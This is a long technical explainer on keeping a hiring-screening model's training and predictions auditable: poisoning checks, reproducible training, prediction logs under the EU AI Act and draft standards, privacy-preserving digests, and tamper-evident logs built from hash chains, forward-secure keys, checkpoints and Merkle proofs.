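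### Checks before the reviewers approve a model

The company can still make corruption harder by combining checks that fail in different ways.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Invented employers, copied applications, sudden changes in one employer's hiring reports | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Tests on held-out data | A general loss of accuracy, or errors in a group that the reviewers test separately | A trigger that isn't in the test data |
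| Comparison with a reference model | The influence of one data source | Poison in data that both models used |
| Sandboxed loading | Code that acts when the file loads | Code that stays inactive during the test, and wrong predictions |
| Reproducible training | Changes made during or after training | Poison in the recorded data or code |

**Held-out tests** can find common errors but may miss rare ones. If a fault affects one application in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 has only a 9.5% chance of containing an example. If the company takes the test data from the same poisoned store, about 1% of the test applications could contain the trigger and the attacker's false label. The model's answers would match those labels, so the test would count them as correct. At least part of the test set should therefore come from hiring results that the company has confirmed separately.

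A **reference model** can show how much one employer affects the scores. The company trains a second model without that employer's data, then has both models score the employer's applications. If the applications contain a trigger, the reference model should score them very differently because it was not trained on the trigger. Some difference is normal, since models usually do better on data they trained on. Leaving out each of 2,000 employers separately would take 2,000 training runs, but leaving out groups of 100 would take only 20. Grouping would also help if several dishonest employers were in the same group.

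In **sandboxed loading**, a reviewer opens the candidate in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, credentials or real applications. The machine records any attempt to start a program or open an unexpected file. Qin and colleagues similarly loaded suspected pickle files in an isolated container to find out which ones really used pickle. Sandboxed loading has to come before any other test that loads the model, because otherwise any malicious code in it would run on the reviewers' own machines.

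### Repeating the training run

If a second team repeats the training run from a model's provenance record and gets identical weights, the original trainer almost certainly followed the recorded process. But the second team will also reproduce any backdoor that came from the recorded data, so an exact match doesn't replace data validation.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can plant their lattice-based backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while using the right algorithm and data. It would be safer if the reviewers chose the seed and the second team used its own copy of a standard random number generator.

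Exact repetition is often difficult because computers round the results of calculations, which makes the order of addition matter. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and may combine their results in a different order each time, which can cause tiny rounding differences. These can grow during training because each step builds on the last. Different types of GPU may also organise the same calculation differently. In a tree model, a rounding difference can change the test at a branch, and therefore everything below it.

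Controlled conditions can make training exactly repeatable. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes repeating language model training exactly on matching hardware and software, with deterministic settings and the saved state of the random number generator. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to get identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer records certain rounding decisions, and the auditor reuses them.

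If the results still differ, the two sides can compare the weights halfway through the run, then keep halving the range in which the difference first appeared. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the weights differ. The screening company may not need any of this, because XGBoost can often give identical results on ordinary processors if the data, settings and software are the same.

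Without an exact match, the company must decide how much the models' predictions may differ. There is no universal tolerance, but the company can measure normal variation by training the same model ten times and scoring the same 10,000 applications with each version. Suppose that between any two versions, 99% of the scores differ by less than two points and no more than 40 applications fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 60. If a candidate model differs from these versions by more than that, the difference needs an explanation.

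A tolerance also lets a dishonest trainer make small changes undetected. *ReplayAudit* warns that these changes can add up even if each one falls within the limit. If the company trained each month's model by updating the previous one, an unnoticed shift of one point a month could reach 12 points in a year. Occasionally retraining from scratch would reveal the shift, but not necessarily a backdoor, because a backdoored model can give normal scores to all 10,000 test applications. Exact repetition is therefore worth some extra cost for a model that affects so many people's chances of a job.

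## What to record about each prediction

Suppose the screening model gives an applicant a low score on 4 December 2026, and the applicant complains to the employer the following March. By then the company has released three newer versions of the model. To investigate, it needs to know which version produced the score, from what input, for which employer, when, and what the recruiter did next. Hashes and signatures protect the model file but don't record individual predictions. The company therefore needs to log each prediction, and it can't later fill in a field it forgot to record.

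The AI Act doesn't list the fields to log for a hiring model. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) notes that the Act's only minimum list of log contents applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems have to choose fields based on the questions they expect to answer.

### A complete record

This is the record for the applicant's score, with shortened digests:

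| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Inference | What kind of entry this is |
| Time | 2026-12-04T09:14:07.318Z | When the model ran |
| Sequence number | 8,114,206 | Whether any entries are missing |
| Request identifier | 7c41…d9e2 | Which call this was |
| Caller | Employer 0417, recruitment software | Who asked for the score |
| Applicant | Code 93f0…5b7c | Whom the score concerns |
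| Model digest | 5e1c…90ab | Which model ran |
| Preprocessing version | 7.0 | Which code turned the CV into numbers |
| Input reference | Input store, item 58aa…0713 | Where to find the CV |
| Input digest | b94e…6d31, key 12 | Whether that CV is the one the model scored |
| Output | 58 | The score |
| Threshold applied | 60 | Why the application went to the unread pile |
| Warnings | One employment date unreadable | Whether the score was doubtful |
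| Human override | 11:52, recruiter 22 moved the application to the main list because the unreadable job lasted eight years | What happened next |

The service should record the digest of the files it loaded rather than a version name from a settings file, because the name would still be "version 7" if someone swapped the model. The model digest in the table is the root digest of the manifest, so it already covers the preprocessing code and the threshold. Recording these separately as well makes the log easier to search and may expose a mismatch. For example, if an insider raised one country's threshold to 75, every later record from that country would show 75.

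Some models also use outside data, such as a list of recognised qualifications that changes every month. Mahale recommends saving any external information that a system read, and the time, because a later rerun with different information is not a fair comparison. These recommendations are for AI agents, which take many steps and often make random choices. A screening model that gives the same score for the same input is easier to investigate, because the company can run the saved CV through the saved files and check whether it gets 58 again.

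The override happens more than two and a half hours after the score, so the service should store it as a second entry with the same request identifier. Editing the first entry would require permission to change old records, which nobody should have.

An entry with only "override: yes" would be of little use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight, because it lacks the information needed to judge whether anyone could have intervened effectively. For the screening model, that information includes who made the change, why, and whether the recruiter saw the warning. The company should also record when a recruiter opens an application. Otherwise, a month without overrides could mean either that recruiters agreed with every score or that nobody looked at the unread pile.

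### Joining the inference log to other logs

The company keeps other logs for other purposes:

| Log | Example entry | Identifiers for joining it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Request 7c41…d9e2 received a score of 58 | Request, caller, model digest |
| Administrative | Two reviewers approved model 5e1c…90ab | Model digest, employee |
| Security | The service refused employer 0417's expired token at 09:13 | Caller |
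| Performance | Request 7c41…d9e2 took 340 milliseconds | Request |

An investigator can use the request identifier to find the score, the delay and any later override. They can then look up the model digest in the administrative log to see who approved that model and when it went live. They can also look up the caller's identity in the security log, where a series of refused tokens just before the request might suggest that someone else was using the employer's account.

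Keeping the logs separate lets an engineer investigate a slow server without seeing applicants' scores. The request identifier appears in several logs, so it should be a random value that contains no personal details.

The employer's recruitment software records the last steps of each application, such as the interview and the rejection letter. Mahale recommends that every company involved record a common identifier and that the documentation state which company holds which records. The screening service should therefore return the request identifier with the score, and the employer should save both. Without the identifier, the two companies would have to match records by name and time, which would go wrong whenever the same person applied for two jobs.

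### The draft European logging standard

The European standards body CEN published a draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), in May 2026. It defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time, including an expected change that doesn't happen. For the screening company, that could be an hourly file check that never ran or an employer who stopped sending outcome reports. A program that writes an entry only when something happens would miss both, so the company also needs a program that looks for overdue entries.

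In the draft, traceability under the AI Act means that an authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than explaining one applicant's score. A provider might achieve it with model digests and some information about each use, and still be unable to say why a particular person scored 58.

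The traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The provider chooses a level that suits the system's purpose, then answers questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, including whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

This could have large consequences for a hiring model. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person affected is unaware of it. An applicant who wrongly lost a job to someone else usually can't get it back, and may never learn that a model was involved. Discrimination against a small group might show up only in a full year's figures. A provider that considers this carefully could easily conclude that it needs to keep its logs for longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

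The draft groups the events to log by purpose. The examples here apply its categories to the screening model:

| Category in the draft | Example for the screening model |
|---|---|
| Events for analysing hazardous situations | The rejection rate in one country doubles overnight |
| Signs of a possible substantial modification | Someone changes the threshold |
| Events for post-market monitoring | Recruiters override many scores for one type of job |
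| Events that help deployers monitor the system | The service can't read part of a CV |

A substantial modification is an unplanned change after release that affects the system's legal compliance or intended purpose. Two clauses in the draft cover hazardous situations, and remote biometric identification has extra requirements. Clause 5.4.3 covers log protection and privacy.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and the status of both standards

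The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard contains the technical specification, while the European one adapts it to the AI Act and maps its clauses to the Act's requirements.

The draft international standard that CEN circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the usual parts of a log entry: a timestamp, a source, an event code, the content and an indication of severity. The sample record has all of these except severity, which the company could add to each warning. The draft also recommends that entries appear in the order the events happened, where possible. Sequence numbers help because the clocks on different machines rarely match exactly.

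On privacy, the draft requires an organization to identify its confidentiality and integrity requirements and to protect information according to what its users need it for. For example, a tester and an engineer monitoring the live service need different information from a log. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association VDE, the required log contents include details of errors and how the system handled them, with user identities only where privacy permits.

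Neither standard creates a legal presumption that a system meets the Act's logging requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international version is finished, but still lists the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the international version as a final draft too.

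The European standard is further behind. Mahale reports that public consultation on prEN 18229-1 ran until 20 August 2026, and the standard's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The draft may change little before publication. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can skip the formal vote on an AI standard after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but faults that reviewers found could remain in the published text.

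A presumption of conformity also requires the European Commission to cite the finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission cited EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission can't cite the logging standard until CEN finishes it. The screening company can use the drafts as a checklist now, but it should expect to revise its log format.

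### Full inputs, pseudonyms and keyed digests

The best evidence of why an applicant scored 58 is the CV itself, which is also the most sensitive thing the company could keep. It has three main choices:

| What the company keeps | Can it check the score later? | What would someone who stole it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| The full CV | Yes, including how the code read the CV | Everything in the CV |
| The model's numerical inputs, with a code instead of a name | Yes, but not how the code read the CV | A work history that may identify the person |
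| A keyed digest of the CV | Only if someone supplies the same CV | Very little without the key |

Recording only the numerical inputs takes little space and leaves out names, but it can hide preprocessing errors. If the preprocessing code misread ten years of experience as two, a rerun from the saved numbers would produce the same low score. Without the original CV to check against, an investigator would conclude that the model had worked correctly.

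Replacing a name with a code, known as pseudonymisation, also protects people less than it seems to. Someone's education and the dates of three jobs may be enough to find them on a professional networking site. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pseudonymised records are still personal data for a company that can link the codes back to people.

A plain hash of a birth date, like one of a threshold file, can be reversed by guessing. People between 18 and 70 have only about 19,000 possible birth dates, so an ordinary laptop can hash them all and find the match in a fraction of a second. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) gives the same warning about hashes of easily guessed fields in AI audit records.

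Adding a different random value to each birth date before hashing doesn't solve the problem if the log stores the random values too. The attacker has to repeat the 19,000 guesses for each record, but six months of records would still take only about 170 billion guesses, or roughly three minutes at a billion a second.

A keyed digest prevents this. It is an HMAC, like the one that can protect a model's digest, but computed from the birth date with a secret key K. An attacker who steals the log but not K can't test a guess. Anyone with K can still test guesses, so the company must store K where people with access to the log can't reach it. The record should include the key's identifier, such as "key 12" in the example, because the company will occasionally need to replace the key.

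The screening company should log a keyed digest of each CV and a reference to it, and keep the CV itself in a separate encrypted store. An authorized investigator can then fetch the CV and confirm that it is the one the model scored, while someone who steals only the log gets neither the CV nor the applicant's name.

### Access, erasure and who may read the log

The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The need to investigate complaints is a much better justification for keeping nine million CVs than the chance that they might be useful one day, provided the company sets a date for deleting them. The company can delete the CVs earlier than the log entries if few complaints arrive after, say, six months.

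Applicants also have a right to a copy of the data about them, including data in logs, so the company has to be able to find one person's records without storing names. It can do this by using a keyed hash of the employer's applicant number as the applicant code. When a request arrives, the company recomputes the code and searches the logs for it.

The right to erasure is harder to reconcile with a reliable log. It has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the company may have to delete a CV but keep the log entry. Deleting entries would also interfere with the hash chains that can make a log tamper-evident. If the CV is stored separately, the company can delete it and leave the log intact. The entry would still show the score, model and time, but the company could repeat the calculation only if the applicant or employer supplied the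 CV.

Each deletion should have its own entry, recording the time and the reason but not the deleted content. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, include verifiable deletion records in a checklist written with a bank's developers and compliance staff. They also ask whether a company records who looked at sensitive data, when and why. Their questions concern data used to test for bias, such as ethnicity, but CVs often reveal similar information, for example through membership of a religious charity. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats written rules for retention and deletion as part of record-keeping.

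In the permission matrix, auditors can read the logs and the serving process can only add to them. The company should add three rules:

- An employer can read the records of its own applicants, but not those of the other 1,999 employers.
- An auditor who needs to open a CV must get a second person's approval.
- A security analyst can see callers, times and scores, with codes in place of applicants' names.

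Outsiders, such as court-appointed experts, sometimes need access too. VDE reports that the draft international standard allows third-party access only if the recipient has permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. An extract of the 20 relevant records is therefore better than a copy of the whole log.

### Storage and sampling

A record like the example takes up about 2 kB, allowing for full digests and longer warnings. For 183 days, or about six months, the company needs

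50,000 × 2 kB × 183 ≈ 18.3 GB

This fits on a cheap memory stick. If CVs average 300 kB, keeping them as well would take about 2.7 TB, which is still affordable. Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit what the company keeps.

Some companies save space by logging only a random sample of requests. A sample is enough to estimate averages, such as how long a typical request takes, but not to reliably investigate one person's prediction. If the company logged 1% of its predictions, an applicant who complained would have a 99% chance of finding no record. An attacker who sent 1,000 test applications would leave only about ten records, which would make the pattern much harder to notice.

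Logging only the rejections is not enough, because an investigator also needs the successful applicant's record to find out whether the model treated two similar applicants differently.

A factory may not need to record every prediction its model makes. If the model scored a vibration sensor 1,000 times a second and each record took up 2 kB, a single machine would produce 18.3 GB in about two and a half hours, and most of the records would be nearly identical. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows different logging frequencies for data streams, including a higher frequency during a cyberattack. The factory could keep every alarm, the readings just before it, and one ordinary reading a minute.

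### When the service can't write to the log

A full disk or broken connection can stop the service from recording a prediction. Even when everything works, an operating system usually holds new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the service returns a score and the power fails before the record is written, the employer has a score but no record of it.

Beshane argues that a system can't guarantee a record will survive a crash if it returns its answer before saving the record, and that using a background program to save it later only hides the problem. Beshane learned this from an earlier version of the system, RuntimeGuard-AI, which recorded decisions in the background. Its published performance claims didn't hold up when tested on the released prototype.

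The new version checks requests to an AI system against a written policy and records each decision. It then returns a signed receipt with the request identifier, the record's sequence number, and a statement of whether the record is durable, meaning that it should survive a crash. Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four requests running at once:

| When the system answers | Durable? | Median time | Requests per second |
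|---|---|---|---|
| After checking the policy, with no record | No record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After handing the record to the operating system | No | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After forcing the record's data to disk | Yes | 16.02 ms | 240 |
| After forcing the data and file details to disk | Yes | 16.01 ms | 244 |

Saving durable records made the system about 112 times slower. Running more requests at once didn't help, because the system saves records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight requests at once, it still handled about 243 requests a second, and each request waited about 32 milliseconds.

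This would be a serious problem for a service with thousands of requests a second, but not for the screening service. At 240 predictions a second, it could record more than 20 million a day, over 400 times as many as it makes, and no recruiter would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. It should therefore calculate the score, save the record to disk, and only then return the score.

If the connection fails after the service has saved the record, the employer's software will probably send the application again. If the new request has the same identifier and contents, Beshane's system returns the original decision without adding a second record. It rejects a request that reuses the identifier with different contents.

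If the system can't save a record, it stops accepting new requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. After a restart, it removes an unfinished last entry but does not open a log that has a damaged complete entry or a missing sequence number. Checking and reading 100,000 records, equal to two days of the screening company's predictions, took just under a second.

The screening model should stop by default when it cannot write to its log, because applications can wait an hour. It should refuse to load a file with the wrong hash for the same reason. Stopping gives an attacker another way to interrupt the service, by filling the log's disk with junk requests. The company can reduce that risk by limiting requests from each caller, setting an alert for well before the disk is full, and providing a second place to write records.

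A model that shuts down overheating machines should keep running when logging fails, because a missing record is less dangerous than a fire. It should save what it can locally and mark the start and end of the gap in the log. The provider has to decide in advance whether the model keeps running, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles logging failures, including full log memory.

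Beshane's experiment used one computer and a simple text-matching policy, with no predictive model, so a company should measure its own service before relying on these times. "Durable" means saved on one machine, which doesn't protect the records if that machine is destroyed. The receipts use Ed25519, a signature scheme based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the December warnings about such curves are a good reason to add a post-quantum signature.

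An employer that holds a receipt can later demand the matching record from the provider. If the provider can't produce it, the receipt is signed evidence that the record once existed. A receipt can't prove that the model calculated the score, and it doesn't stop an administrator who controls the software, the keys and the log from replacing all three.

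## Making logs that reveal tampering

The permission matrix gives nobody the right to change an old log entry, but whoever administers the machines that store the log can turn the permissions off, edit old entries and turn the permissions back on. An intruder who has taken over the administrator's account can do the same. The provider therefore also needs a tamper-evident log, in which a later change leaves a trace that someone else can find.

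### Linking the entries with hashes

The usual method is a hash chain. Each record goes through a hash function H together with the result for the record before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

The log stores each hᵢ beside its record, and a fixed value h₀ starts the chain. The last value, called the head, depends on every record and on their order.

A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the log contains three scores, 58, 71 and 64, and h₀ is 100. The toy function multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the score and keeps the last three digits:

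h₁ = 7 × 100 + 58 = 758

h₂ = 7 × 758 + 71 = 5,377 → 377

h₃ = 7 × 377 + 64 = 2,703 → 703

A checker recalculates each value and compares it with the stored one.

| Change to the log | First value that fails | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the first score from 58 to 68 | 7 × 100 + 68 = 768 | 758 |
| Delete the second entry | 7 × 758 + 64 = 5,370 → 370 | 703 |
| Swap the second and third entries | 7 × 758 + 64 = 5,370 → 370 | 703 |

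Deleting and swapping give the same mismatch because in both cases the 64 follows the 58. Sequence numbers show whether an entry is missing or has moved. If the attacker tries to hide the edit by changing the stored 758 to 768, the second entry fails instead, because its value should now be 447.

The toy function would be useless in practice, because anyone can find other scores that lead to 703. SHA-256 makes it infeasible to find a different set of records with the same head.

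### What a chain alone misses

An intruder can edit the first score and then recalculate everything after it. The toy log's values become 768, 447 and 193, and the log passes the check. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do it.

Cutting entries off the end of the log is even easier. Without its third entry, the toy log is still a valid chain of two entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity software, explains that the start of a valid chain is always a valid chain too, so the checker needs the head and the number of entries from a separate source. Cutting off the end helps intruders because the latest entries record the break-in.

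Other records are missing because the system never saved them. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that allows or refuses the actions of AI agents and records its decisions in hash chains. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before writing it to disk, then crashed it. The records of seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed its check. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the chains with the clients' own records. When the database wrote each record to disk before confirming it, the same comparison found no missing records in 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of failure and 155,946 requests.

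A record can also be false from the start. An intruder who controls the serving process could send the employer a score of 80 but log 58, and the chain would then protect the false record. Cryptography applied afterwards can't correct it, though the employer's copy of the score would not match the log.

### Keys that change after every entry

In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to stop an intruder from recalculating old entries. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999. The logging machine starts with a secret key A₁ and shares it with a trusted second machine. For each entry, it calculates a tag and the next key:

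zᵢ = HMAC_Aᵢ(hᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

It stores the tag zᵢ with the entry and erases Aᵢ.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds only the key A₅₀₀₁. Calculating A₅₀₀₀ from it would mean reversing the hash function, which preimage resistance prevents, so the intruder can't make valid tags for altered older entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The second machine can check every tag because it can calculate all the keys from A₁.

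It also makes deleting entries from the end of the log harder to hide. If the intruder deletes the last ten, the next entry needs A₄₉₉₁, which no longer exists on the logging machine, so the log can only stop there. The second machine should treat a log that stops while the service is still running as a warning.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after the break-in, the intruder can write anything to the log or delete all of it. Cryptography can expose the deletion but can't prevent it. The screening company also has to decide who keeps A₁. Anyone who has it can forge the entire log, so if the company keeps it, the tags can't reveal tampering by the company itself.

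Bellare and Yee formally defined this kind of protection in 1997. According to *VCT* (2026), Holt's Logcrypt made it easier for third parties to check a log, and Ma and Tsudik reduced the space needed.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a forward-secure logging system for Linux. Nitro records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, so on a screening server it would log an intruder's actions but not the applicants' scores. It is designed for the short time between the start of an attack and the moment the attacker gains full control. Nitro tags each entry immediately, inside the operating system's kernel, and then replaces the key. It combines the tags into one running tag for each processor core and encrypts any saved copies. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder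 could delete recent entries, restore an older tag and pass the check.

Zhao and colleagues ran each test 30 times on virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in realistic ones. Under stress, it lost at most 2.17% of its log data, while QuickLog2, another tamper-evident system, lost 31% to 98%. Even a 2% loss is too much for a log of predictions, though it may be tolerable in a log of system activity.

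### Checkpoints that someone else keeps

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's state at one moment. It contains the number of entries n, the head hₙ and the time t:

C = Sign(sk, n ‖ hₙ ‖ t)

The company sends each checkpoint to a party it doesn't control, such as an auditor. In the toy example, the auditor would have a checkpoint that records three entries and the head 703. An altered and recalculated log has the head 193, and a shortened log has only two entries, so neither matches the checkpoint.

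The signature prevents the company from denying that it issued the checkpoint, but who keeps the copies matters more. An insider with the signing key can sign a new checkpoint for an altered log, and can also replace the old checkpoints if only the company keeps them.

Entries written since the last checkpoint are unprotected. At 50,000 predictions a day, an average of 2,083 entries build up between hourly checkpoints, or 35 if the company sends one every minute. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint yet. A checkpoint is only a few kilobytes even with a post-quantum signature, so the company has little reason to wait a whole day. The auditor should raise an alarm if a checkpoint doesn't arrive, because an intruder might stop sending them.

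A dishonest company could also fork its log, keeping two versions and showing one to the auditor and the other to a court. Each version would pass its own check. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested forks and other changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those to the last event, and none of the forks. Saving a digest for each batch of events exposed every edit and deletion. The researchers detected the forks only by comparing them with digests published outside the system. Everyone who receives checkpoints should therefore compare them with each other.

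Write-once storage prevents changes instead of revealing them. Schneier and Kelsey suggested recordable CDs or paper printouts, and many cloud services now offer storage that prevents files from being deleted before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The company should find out whether its own administrators can lift the restriction or close the account. It should also keep CVs out of this storage, because it may have to delete one before that date.

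Schneier and Kelsey proposed another inexpensive measure, having machines record each other's chain values. If the company's 20 servers did this every hour, an intruder on one server would have to alter the other 19 logs too to hide a change. An administrator of all 20 could still do that. The service could also return the latest head with each score for the employer's software to save, since altering records at 2,000 employers would be much harder.

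### Proving that one record is in the log

Suppose the applicant who scored 58 goes to court, and an expert wants to confirm that the applicant's record was in the log on 4 December. With a hash chain, the expert needs all the later records to follow the chain from that record to the head.

A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof. The company can build one from log records in the same way as from portions of a model file. If four records have the digests a, b, c and d, the root of the tree is

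root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the third record is in the log, the company gives the expert the record, d and H(a ‖ b). The expert then:

1. hashes the record to get c;
2. calculates H(c ‖ d);
3. joins H(a ‖ b) to the front of the result and hashes again;
4. compares the answer with the root in the auditor's checkpoint.

The digests the company supplies are an inclusion proof. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses a similar four-record example to show that changing any record changes every digest above it, up to the root. Real systems, including Beshane's, hash single records slightly differently from pairs of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.

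The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many digests as the one below. Six months of predictions produce 9.15 million records, and log₂ 9,150,000 is about 23.1, so the proof needs about 24 digests of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total.

Checking the whole chain would mean reading all 18.3 GB and would show the expert millions of other applicants' scores. Even if the company had chained digests of the records instead of the records, a proof for an average record would need the digests of 4.6 million later ones, about 146 MB. An inclusion proof avoids exposing other applicants' scores, but it shows only that one record is present, not that the log is complete.

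*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) extended the Merkle tree into a "history tree". An auditor with checkpoints from Monday and Tuesday can ask for an incremental proof that Tuesday's log still contains everything in Monday's, in the same order. The company provides just enough digests for the auditor to calculate both roots from the same tree. Sigstore's public log uses the same idea.

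For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove that an event was in the log using 3 KB of data, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. It added 1,750 events a second on one processor core. They stress that tamper evidence requires auditing. If the company knows that nobody will check an entry, it can alter the entry undetected.

### What the measurements show

Hash chaining takes very little time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a Python library that keeps hash-chained records of how an AI-assisted conclusion was reached. Over 10,000 events on one processor core, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add a plain entry to a list. The chain was 93 times slower, but recording 50,000 predictions a day would take only 1.1 seconds of processor time. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. At that rate, the company could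 check six months of predictions in just under two minutes.

Saving each of Beshane's records durably took 16 milliseconds, about 700 times as long as Nakrani's hashing, although on a different computer. Putting 100,000 of them into a signed Merkle tree took another 97 milliseconds in total.

A single chain limits how quickly a system can add records, because each entry has to wait for the one before it. On a laptop, one of Shaw's chains handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second, about 100 times the screening service's average rate, while keeping nearly all responses under half a second.

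Nakrani also tested whether the check detects tampering, with 500 random trials for each of four changes: editing an event, reordering two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. The check detected the change in all 2,000 trials.

This result is good evidence that the software works as designed, but weak evidence of how many real attacks the log would reveal. A hash chain detects these changes by construction, as Nakrani points out, so repeating the trials mainly tests for bugs. If attackers chose their changes at random, 500 detections in 500 trials would suggest that fewer than about 0.6% escape detection. But a competent intruder would recalculate the chain, and the trials didn't include that. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could do this, and leaves publishing the head elsewhere to future work. The perfect score for deletions also suggests that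 no trial removed the last event, since a chain by itself can't reveal that.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) offers mathematical proofs instead. Each record has a signature and the same number of hashed fields, so all records are the same size. This is useful because differences in length can give away information. For example, an unusually long entry in the screening log might mean that the service had trouble reading someone's CV.

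Kao proves that for a record with k fields,

P(forged record) ≤ k × P(hash collision) + P(forged signature)

where each term is an efficient attacker's chance of success. Anyone who could regularly forge records could therefore also break the hash function or the signature scheme. This covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no number of trials can do. But the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't have the signing key, and Kao leaves forward security for later work. In tests with 10,000 to 1 million artificial events, making a record took 28.4 microseconds on one processor thread. Kao's company has applied for patents on some details of the implementation.

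### Signing every prediction or using a blockchain

In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes that providers sign every model output. Each signature would cover the time, a sequence number, and digests of the request, the output and the model's weights. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, as an individual draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

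Like Beshane's receipts, these signatures would give the employer evidence immediately rather than at the next checkpoint, but they wouldn't prove which model ran. They would also let the employer detect whether anyone changed the score in transit.

The draft also makes old signatures harder to check. Providers would remove a replaced key from their public list after a recommended 30 days and keep it in their own archive. An employer disputing a December score in March might have to ask the provider for the key, so employers should save the key along with the signature.

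Signing each prediction individually would also take a lot of storage. The draft uses 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, which the December warnings have put in doubt, and Sharif plans to add ML-DSA later. An ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes, so the signatures for six months of predictions would take about 30 GB, more than the log itself. Signing one checkpoint an hour would take 14.5 MB over the same period. The company could get most of the benefit of individual signatures by signing a Merkle root every minute and sending each employer an inclusion proof.

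A blockchain is a public record that many independent computers maintain, so no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues put one 32-byte digest on the blockchain for each batch of events, with a link to the previous digest. They measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network to estimate the fees. Recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of it. At those prices, hourly checkpoints for the screening log would cost about $60,000 a year on Ethereum and $20 on the cheaper network.

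A blockchain's main advantage over an independent auditor is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a public log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree. The blockchain doesn't hold the records, so the screening company could still lose them or refuse to produce them. It also can't show that the company logged every prediction. The company and its customers can name an auditor in their contracts, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

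### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

If the company builds the chain directly from the records and later has to delete one by law, nobody can recalculate the hash for that entry. The company can avoid this by putting a keyed digest of each record into the chain instead:

cᵢ = HMAC_rᵢ(recordᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

Here rᵢ is a new random key that the company stores with the record, outside the chain. To erase the record, the company deletes it and rᵢ but keeps cᵢ. The chain still passes its check, and inclusion proofs for other records still work. Without rᵢ, nobody can use cᵢ to test guesses about what the record contained.

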